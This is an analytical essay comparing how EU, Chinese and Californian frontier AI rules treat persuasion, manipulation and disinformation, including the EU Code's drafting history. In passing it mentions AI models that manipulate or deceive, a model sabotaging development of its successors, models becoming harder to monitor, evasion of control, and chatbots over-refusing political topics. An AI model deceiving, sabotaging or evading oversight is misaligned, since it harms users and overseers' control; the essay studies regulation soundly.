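# Why manipulation and information harms are counted differently in Chinese, EU and Californian frontier AI rules

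## Three rulebooks and what it means for a harm to be counted

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those used in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. China, the European Union and California have written rules that apply to the companies that develop them. The EU and California each use a list of harms, and the lists share many of the same entries, including mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The rules are less consistent about AI that changes what people believe.

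Suppose a company trains a model that can persuade a fair number of voters to support a candidate. If the company has signed the EU's code of practice and wants to offer the model in Europe, it must assess that ability before release and report the result to the regulator. If it offers the model to the public in China, officials first test the model's answers, mainly for forbidden content. In California the company doesn't have to report this ability to anyone, because the state's frontier law, SB 53, counts deaths, serious injuries and property losses.

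### Who made the rules and whom they bind

The European rules consist of a voluntary code and a binding law, the AI Act, which puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the Act's definition, which covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The effect can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

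Regulators cannot easily observe "high-impact capabilities", so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

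The voluntary part is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, especially its Safety and Security chapter (here "the Code"). Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the nine months of drafting. In a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced that it would not sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

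The benefit of signing the Code is a little unclear. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will presume a company that follows the Code is also following the Act. But under the Code's own objectives, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

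The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a press report that the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of recent safety incidents, the effects in the EU, the companies' changes in practice, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Manipulation is not among the topics in that account, so we can infer little yet from its inclusion in the Code about how hard anyone will press companies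 on it.

China's rule predates the Code and has no computing-power threshold. In July 2023 the government issued binding Interim Measures for generative AI services, under which chatbot output must reflect "core socialist values". Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

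In practice, officials generally apply that phrase to all public-facing generative AI, including ordinary chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The article drew on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. Some industry insiders reported that officials had also applied the phrase to products meant only for business customers. A small firm's chatbot therefore needs a filing, while a very large model used only inside the laboratory may not. By August 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 190 models, already far beyond the handful of companies that the Code's drafters had in mind.

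SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding statute. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties fall only on large developers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

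California's compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside SB 53. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the list of harms.

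### What counting does

A harm counts under a frontier rule if it triggers duties under that rule. The Code requires every signatory always to assess four named risks, including "harmful manipulation". For each risk, the company gathers outside evidence, runs evaluations on the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its likelihood and severity. It then compares the estimate with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is over the limit, the company has to reduce it before going ahead. The company sends the AI Office a report on all of this before the model reaches the market.

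The public may learn little of this. CSET complains that signatories need to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the market.

California relies more on publication. A large frontier developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk on its website and follow it. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. By default, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no ban on releasing models whose risk is too high, though the Future of Privacy Forum found one in a New York bill from the same period.

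All of these assessments are limited to "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident of a listed kind. A company that measured its model's effect on voters could keep the result to itself without breaching SB 53. Some developers report on persuasion voluntarily, but they decide what to test and when to stop testing.

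In China, the duty is essentially to pass an inspection. According to Bit Wise, companies submit lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions, and they open accounts through which provincial officials can try the model before launch. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. The authorities do not publish what they test for, though everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected content control to be central. The inspection covers what the service will tell people, and nothing in that account suggests that anyone measures how far the model can shift a reader's opinion.

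The table compares the three instruments. The "object protected" entries for the EU and California follow the wording of the rules. The Chinese trigger phrase does not specify a harm, so the Chinese entries are an interpretation of it.

| Instrument | Listed harms | Object protected | Duty triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary, under the binding AI Act) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Assess each risk, bring it within preset limits, report to the AI Office before release |
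| China's Interim Measures, Article 17 (binding) | No list; the trigger is a service's capacity to shape public opinion or mobilize people | Political and social order, as the state defines it | Security assessment and filing, with official testing before public launch |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Mass death or injury, or billion-dollar property loss, through weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or evasion of control | Life, bodily safety, property | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents and internal-use risks to the state |

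Other law may still cover a harm that a frontier rule omits. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess risks to civic discourse and elections, whether or not AI is involved. Separate duties under the AI Act to disclose and label AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) says they are meant to reduce deception and manipulation. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, by the count in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Platform rules apply to the company that distributes a message and labelling rules apply to the content itself, whereas the Code and SB 53 require the developer to look for dangers in the model, ideally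 before anyone has used it for harm.

Frontier rules may not be the right place to regulate manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that the AI Act treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models, and finds no good reason why large-scale manipulation should meet that condition. Many weaker models can manipulate people too. The paper also argues that the compute threshold may miss a modest model that is deeply embedded in important institutions and catch a huge one that hardly anyone uses. This is a good objection to the EU's design, but it has less force against the Chinese trigger, which depends on public exposure, not model size.

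### Persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and banned content

Arguments about this subject often treat four different things as one. The broadest is *persuasion*, which means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour by any communication, honest or not. It includes cases that few people would want a law against. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an experiment in which 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. Three rounds of conversation lowered their belief by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months.

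*Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses a person's awareness or judgement. In another experiment in the same survey, 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI tool that gave biased suggestions. Their views moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30 percent noticed the bias.

*Disinformation* is falsehood spread on purpose, such as a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing, sent out the night before an election. *Banned content* is whatever a state forbids, even if it is neither false nor manipulative. China, for example, bans accurate chatbot answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

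These categories overlap because they depend on different questions. Whether a message is true doesn't determine whether its target understands what is going on, and neither determines whether the message is legal. For example, a campaign of lies may persuade nobody, while a manipulator can use only true statements and choose which ones the target sees.

Bengio and colleagues report a common distinction in which manipulation influences people in pursuit of a goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest, rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They add that this distinction is contentious in practice, with researchers disagreeing about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

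A chatbot whose owner has told it to favour one party might offer only accurate facts and sound arguments to a user who knows she is talking to a machine but does not know about the instruction. This is rational persuasion if the test is the quality of the arguments, but manipulation if the test is whether she is aware of how she is being influenced. A test based on intention is harder still to apply to the companion apps that Bengio and colleagues discuss, which their makers tuned to keep users engaged and which ended up reinforcing harmful beliefs, though nobody had set out to change those beliefs.

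A regulator who applies SB 53 never has to decide such a case. Chinese officials can mostly avoid doing so too, because they can look at what a service tells people and whether the public can use it. The EU's drafters took on the question with an entry that covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". Because plain persuasion is among the means, the entry's scope depends largely on how a company's assessors, and eventually the AI Office, interpret "distortion".

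## The EU code's listing of harmful manipulation

### Where the entry comes from

The EU treated threats to elections as a "systemic risk" before it had any rules for AI models. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 uses the term for the risks to civic discourse and elections that the largest platforms must assess. The Commission keeps adding services to that group. According to LexisNexis' *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform under DSA* (2026), it added WhatsApp's Channels feature, which is used to broadcast to large audiences, and gave Meta until mid-May 2026 to comply with duties that include assessing the risk of electoral manipulation. The act still does not cover private WhatsApp messages.

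The AI Act of 2024 took the term "systemic risk" from the Digital Services Act but defined it differently. The Digital Services Act imposes heavier duties on platforms because of their size, and those platforms must examine every risk the law lists. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a risk must both damage society and be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

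The condition that a risk be specific to the most advanced models matters a lot for information harms. Few people would deny that flooding an election with invented news damages society, but a small, cheap model can write such news, so it is much less clear that the risk meets this condition. Most of the dispute over the Code's list was about how strictly to interpret the word "specific".

Recital 110 of the Act supports a broader reading. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but create no duties. This one's examples of systemic risk from general-purpose models include information harms such as harm to democratic processes, the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. The AI Office started from the same reading. In a question-and-answer document that IEU Monitoring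 (2024) reposted, it named disinformation at scale as an example of systemic risk, alongside easier development of chemical and biological weapons.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The article separately bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

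Article 5 applies to finished AI systems, however small the model inside them, while the Code's entry applies to the model itself, before other companies build anything on it. The entry is also broader because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour. A tool that left millions of people with a false belief about a candidate, without demonstrably changing what any of them did, would probably be outside the Article 5 ban but could still fall under the Code.

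### From disinformation to manipulation

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, including "persuasion and manipulation". A summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, says this entry covers risks to democratic values and human rights from large-scale disinformation or misinformation, and from loss of trust in the media. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin cites two more examples from the entry, election interference and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The last of these can happen without anyone intending it, because millions of people who put their questions to the same few models may come away with the same simplified answers.

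The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, renamed the entry to "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and dropped disinformation, misinformation and trust in the media. The new entry covered large-scale election interference and coordinated, sophisticated campaigns that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour. It also tied the risk to advanced models' abilities in autonomy, persuasion and manipulation.

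The drafters published the criteria they used to choose the risks. Some came from the Act's definition and others from the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads and whether it can be reversed. Another three were practical, requiring that major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk, that the model's developer could assess it, and that someone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. These practical criteria probably explain part of the change. A developer can test whether its model would help run a covert campaign, but it would struggle to measure in its own laboratory how much one model has reduced trust in newspapers.

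The second draft also split the list in two. Signatories had to treat five risks as systemic but only had to consider a second group, which included "democratic processes" and the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful content. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre think tank analysis, reports that critics said this hierarchy had no basis in the Act. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that companies would have wide discretion to decide whether anything amounted to election manipulation.

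The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, after 336 submissions on the second. Its compulsory list had four entries: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation". Large-scale illegal discrimination, which had been compulsory in the December draft, moved to a second list headed "for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". That list also included risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights.

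### The negotiators' protest

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Meyer (2025) published the full letter in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and current and former members from the centre-right, centre-left, liberal and Green groups. They also included Carme Artigas, who represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council.

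They wrote that the draft had suddenly made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", and that they had never agreed to this. They argued that capabilities and reach determine which models the rules cover, and that the provider of a covered model must then assess every systemic risk the model poses, much as a large platform must under the Digital Services Act. They believed the drafters had taken the test for selecting models and also applied it to the risks. They added that a code of practice cannot lawfully narrow an act of the legislature.

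To show what was at stake, they imagined providers that adopt extreme political positions, facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation, or restrict freedom of information. Benifei told Meyer that he thought the United States was pressuring the Commission. He also said he had met the AI Office's experts and expected improvements. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was chairing part of the drafting, said the drafters looked forward to engaging with the suggestions.

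The letter overstated its case in two respects. Harmful manipulation was still compulsory in the third draft, so a company could not skip a scenario in which a foreign government uses its model to manipulate voters. The second list was also not entirely voluntary. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories "shall" also select other systemic risks that they can reasonably foresee, provided that these are specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. However, the company decided whether that condition applied, and Meyer quotes an official summary of the draft that described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess". A company that read the summary first could easily have concluded that it had no duty to assess them.

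The comparison with the Digital Services Act is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act's definition requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. The wording the negotiators agreed to is better evidence of the law than their later account of what they meant. Their best argument is Recital 110, which names false content and harm to democratic processes as systemic risks. Some of its examples would have little purpose if "specific" excluded these risks.

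### Arguments for a short list and a long one

The experts who led the drafting defended the narrow reading on legal grounds. In their statement, printed with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said that the link to frontier capabilities is the core of the Act's definition. They asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

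The drafters also had a practical reason, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes and disputes. They accepted that the risks on the second list were serious but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They mentioned data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as gatekeepers. This reasoning has some merit. If a platform's recommendation system spreads a false story, the platform can change the system, which the company that trained the model behind the story usually cannot do. A short list also leaves more time to evaluate each risk, and a serious evaluation takes weeks.

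Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, wanted a still shorter list. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, it found only cyber offence concrete enough to be compulsory. It objected to the entry on harmful manipulation partly because it saw no convincing evidence that top model performance plays a major role in misinformation on platforms. It also objected that the draft left developers to define "harmful" and "manipulation", although their commercial interests can conflict with public health. It argued that a large company could produce test results that look relevant, while a small open project that depends on scientific consensus would have no accepted method to follow. It suggested moving harmful manipulation to the second list until the next review.

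The second part of this, the problem of definitions, still holds, but the first part is now weaker. The experiments in the International AI Safety Report show that conversation with a model can change people's minds, though they don't establish how much misinformation on platforms depends on the best models.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group based in Washington, argued for the long list. It pointed out that the Act expects systemic risks to grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Many products are built on an advanced model, so the model can spread an old problem much further than before, and the group thought this should be enough to list the problem. It also disputed that other laws fill the gap. The Digital Services Act binds an AI company only if the company also runs a very large platform or search engine, and most of the AI Act's protections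 for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, whose makers often can't change the underlying model.

Another objection was that the third draft required independent assessors to examine only the risks that the company had selected, so nobody had to check whether it had left one out. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) also published a joint letter from civil-society participants in the drafting, who warned that the draft would make a poor model for later technical standards and diverged from the international scientific consensus. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three working groups, told the AI Office that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

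Companies and the US government pushed in the other direction. Torchio and Goodger report that industry, especially foreign companies, strongly opposed strict risk measures and repeatedly said they might not sign. US administration representatives also tried to influence the talks. This pressure targeted the Code as a whole, and neither Torchio and Goodger nor Meyer reports that the US government or a large AI company asked for changes to the manipulation entry.

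Neither side had a reading of "specific" that easily supported its position. If it means that only the most advanced models can cause the harm, manipulation probably doesn't qualify, since weaker models can manipulate people too, and the entry should be removed. If it means that advanced models make the harm considerably worse, manipulation qualifies, but so might discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. The drafters needed a reading between these two to keep manipulation on the compulsory list and move discrimination off it, but they never spelled one out.

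### What changed in the final text

The final version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, kept the same four compulsory risks in Appendix 1.4, now called "specified systemic risks". It replaced the heading about "potential consideration" with Appendix 1.1, which names the five types of harm from the Act's definition and gives examples under them. Signatories must draw on these examples when they list the risks their model could pose.

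| Version | The compulsory entry | Related harms outside the entry |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Persuasion and manipulation", including large-scale disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media | No second list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation", including large-scale election interference | Democratic processes and harmful content, which signatories had to consider |
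| Third draft, March 2025 | "Harmful manipulation" | Democratic processes and fundamental rights, "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | "Harmful manipulation" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Democratic processes, false content and freedom of expression, as examples that signatories must draw on |

The final text still ranks risks to some degree, although Torchio and Goodger welcomed it because they read it as having dropped the ranking. A signatory must address the four specified risks whatever it thinks of them. It must address any other risk only if its own analysis finds that the risk is systemic, and one essential characteristic of a systemic risk is still that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The signatory must also judge the four specified risks more strictly, by setting measurable levels of capability called risk tiers, whereas it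 may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

The negotiators won a partial concession. Companies must now consider risks from false content and risks to democratic processes, and describe to the AI Office how they did so, but they may still conclude that neither kind of risk is systemic.

### Reading the entry

The Code's entry on harmful manipulation covers risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This probably includes a model misleading people to reach a goal of its own, because Appendix 1.3 lists a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully, "e.g. to manipulate or deceive", as a source of risk. The word "enabling", though, suggests that someone else does the distorting with the model as a tool, as in the neighbouring entries on weapons and cyberattacks.

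The word "strategic" seems to exclude unplanned influence, such as a chatbot flattering its users and agreeing with their delusions. Torchio and Goodger raise such cases, some of which have ended in self-harm, and place them under public mental health, one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. The first draft's homogenised knowledge would also have trouble qualifying as harmful manipulation, because nobody plans it.

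The target must be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The December wording did not include decision-makers, and adding them is important because manipulation can do large-scale damage without reaching many people. Using a model to mislead a defence minister in a crisis, or a few central bankers, could fall under the entry. This fits the Code's description elsewhere of "asymmetric impact" as typical of systemic risks, meaning that a small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

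The entry lists the means of manipulation as "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". Because of the "or", a campaign could qualify even if everything it told people were true. The entry also includes "significantly enhancing" these capabilities, presumably compared with what a manipulator could achieve without the model, but the drafters did not specify the baseline. Almost any current model significantly enhances what a single amateur writing posts by hand can do, while a well-funded agency that already employs hundreds of writers may gain mostly by cutting costs.

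The entry then lists "multi-turn interactions", conversations in which the model responds to a person's objections, as one of the areas of greatest concern. The first draft's concern with disinformation suggested content written once and read by many people. By July the drafters had turned their attention to a model's exchanges with one person at a time, repeated across a population. An evaluator who only asks people to rate model-written articles will therefore miss the conversations that the entry prioritizes.

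The other case is influence that people are unaware of or "cannot reasonably detect". The word "particularly" comes before both cases, so hidden influence makes matters worse but isn't required. A company can't remove the risk by labelling its chatbot as an AI, because users still wouldn't know that someone has instructed it to favour a party.

The entry's last sentence states that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including through exploitation based on protected characteristics (traits such as religion or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination). It doesn't mention elections, which the second draft had named as an example.

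### False content and free expression

False content is also missing from the entry and appears only among the examples in Appendix 1.1, beside illegal, violent, hateful and radicalising content. For example, a small firm might use an ordinary model to fill hundreds of websites with invented local news to sell advertising. The strategic element is missing because the firm is not trying to change anyone's politics and targets nobody in particular. A signatory would have to consider such false content when it lists possible risks, but it could reasonably find that weaker models produce it just as well and take the matter no further.

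The same list of examples includes risks to "freedom of expression and information". These risks can arise when a company does too little about manipulation, for instance if bots drown out everyone else in a debate, or when it does too much. A model that refuses to discuss a party's platform, or weakens every argument about immigration to avoid manipulating someone, leaves users with less information than they could have had. Measures against harmful manipulation could therefore create another of the risks that the company has to consider.

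The Code offers only general help with this tension. One recital encourages safety methods that target a specific danger and leave useful abilities intact, and acknowledges that this takes more technical effort. The second draft also listed persuasion and manipulation among the many risky capabilities that matter for beneficial uses. Persuasion is a hard case because the skill a campaigner uses to mislead voters is much the same as the one a doctor uses to talk a patient into taking her medicine.

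### What a signatory must do

Section 1 described a model that can persuade a fair number of voters to support a candidate. If its developer has signed the Code, it must assess the risk of harmful manipulation without first deciding whether that risk matters. It starts by writing scenarios that describe how the harm could come about. In one, a party's contractors might use the model to run thousands of fake supporters who hold private conversations with undecided voters. In another, a foreign intelligence service might use it to prepare false but convincing briefings for a minister's adviser. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios but gives no figure.

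The company then collects evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, from published research, databases of past incidents, expert interviews or surveys of the people affected. Next it evaluates the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's examples include sets of questions, simulations, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also be as skilled as the likely abusers at drawing out the model's capabilities, so that the company can't report a low score that results from poor prompting.

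Manipulation is awkward to test in this way because whether a message persuades depends on who reads it, whereas a computer can check whether malicious code works. The direct method is to recruit volunteers, let them talk to the model and measure their opinions before and after. This takes time and money, and there are ethical limits on deceiving volunteers about a real election. The cheaper method is to have another model simulate the voter. Both methods would fit the Code's examples, but they may give quite different results.

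The company uses these results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It can express the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". It compares the estimate with the tiers it has set, at least one of which the model must not yet have reached. It also adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for improvements after release.

For manipulation, the tiers are the weakest point in the procedure because each company writes its own. The third draft included two partial examples, one of a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state and one of a model that sabotaged the development of its successors. Neither dealt with manipulation. The drafters had also dropped the second draft's requirement to define tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, because it contradicted the flexibility they wanted to give companies.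 One signatory could therefore set its limit at a certain shift in voting intentions, and another at a model that outperforms professional campaigners. If both reported that they were below the limit, the public and the AI Office would learn little about which model was more dangerous.

If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must act before it proceeds. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or give access only to vetted customers. It may have to restrict, withhold or recall the model. Refusals are unlikely to do much against manipulation, because a request for a moving letter to an undecided neighbour looks the same whether it comes from a volunteer or from an operation that sends fifty thousand such letters. Monitoring how accounts behave over time seems more promising, but it works only while the company runs the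 model itself, not once anyone can download it.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless the company tried and failed to appoint any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. Many models already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references, if the company knows enough about them and has no other reason to think them unsafe. To use this second exception, a company must show, among other things, that its new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. There are many benchmarks for cyber offence, but for manipulation the reliability of the comparison depends on which benchmark the company picks.

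Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would change. The report contains the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. It must also set out how the company intends the model to behave, which topics it is meant to refuse, and its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Disclosing the system prompt helps against manipulation because a provider that had told its own chatbot to favour a political party would have to include that instruction in the report, though the requirement does not cover instructions added by other companies that build on the model.

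Torchio and Goodger regret that regulators receive the full report only at release, when a problem is more expensive to fix. They would like interim reports during development.

The Code binds only its signatories. Meta did not sign, so it is bound only by the Act, which has no list that names harmful manipulation. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office observed that "systemic risk" has to mean the same for every provider, signatory or not, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines. The list stayed in the Code. If the Office wanted Meta to assess manipulation, it would have to argue from Article 3(65) and recital 110, which would reopen the dispute about the word "specific".

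### Making the entry testable

The AI Office has been trying to make the entry on harmful manipulation measurable for companies. A tender for outside technical help with AI safety includes a separate lot on the subject. The Office also works with the code's signatories through a Signatory Taskforce, which held its third meeting on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the meeting covered how to forecast future capabilities and identify manipulation scenarios. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a central proposal for providers to estimate when their future systems may pass the highest risk tier.

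Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI systems behave, presented scenarios at the meeting sorted by the context in which people are exposed to a model's influence. This division is sensible because the entry lists targets and means but no situations. For example, one person might ask a chatbot how to vote, while another argues on a forum with an account he takes for a human being. Both may end up with distorted beliefs, but only the first knows he is talking to a machine, so an evaluator would have to design different experiments for the two cases. The remedies also differ. The developer can change how its chatbot answers political questions, but in the forum case it has to find out who is running the account.

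The Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. It can now demand the evidence behind a company's claim that its model is below the limit for manipulation. Such a request may well be the quickest way to find out how the signatories have defined that limit.

Some critics think better tests won't help enough unless the text changes. In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the entry's mention of democratic processes but called the wording abstract and hard to act on. It wanted the Code to name concrete threats, above all to elections, such as personalised political advertising, deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, and fabricated content about the election itself.

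A list like this would give companies ready-made scenarios and make it harder for them to file a report on manipulation that never mentions a vote. It would also bring back the original difficulty, because the most concrete election threats are often the least specific to advanced models. Cheap, widely available tools can already clone a voice or fake a message from a polling station. The threats that do depend on advanced models, such as long, well-informed conversations with millions of voters, are the hardest to define in advance. Torchio and Goodger expect the next review of the Code by 2027 and want the list of risks to be broader by then.

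## China's public-opinion and social-mobilization test

China requires official review of any service that has 舆论属性或者社会动员能力 (*yúlùn shǔxìng huòzhě shèhuì dòngyuán nénglì*), or "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", however advanced its model is. The dispute over the word "specific" could therefore not have arisen there. *Yúlùn* is the word Communist Party officials use when they talk about "guiding public opinion". *Dòngyuán* can mean calling people out for a political campaign or a war. Regulators used the phrase years before chatbots became popular.

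### From news sites to chatbots

The test started in rules for online news. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration ordered news services to assess the security of new functions with public-opinion or social-mobilization attributes, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. In November 2018 the regulator and the Ministry of Public Security extended the duty to internet services in general.

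Article 2 of the 2018 provisions, in DigiChina's translation (2018), defines the phrase by what a service does. It lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could rouse people to take part in specific activities. A company had to assess itself before launching such a service, and again if new technology changed the service substantially, its user base grew markedly, illegal content had spread on it, or local officials told it to.

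The assessment concerned what people might say to one another and then do together. It covered how the company verified users' real identities, logged their posts and stopped illegal content. It also covered the company's arrangements for helping the police and state security, and its measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization".

The regulator next applied the phrase to algorithms. Under Article 24 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, a provider whose service meets the test must file details including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report within ten working days of starting the service. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. Article 14 of the same rules, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), bans companies from using algorithms to fake likes, manipulate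 trending lists or influence online public opinion. But Article 11 requires companies to promote the official view by displaying information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in trending lists.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, followed in January 2023. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) shows that they repeat the test in Articles 19 and 20 and include question-and-answer dialogue in their definition. They therefore covered chatbots before any rule dealt with generative AI by name.

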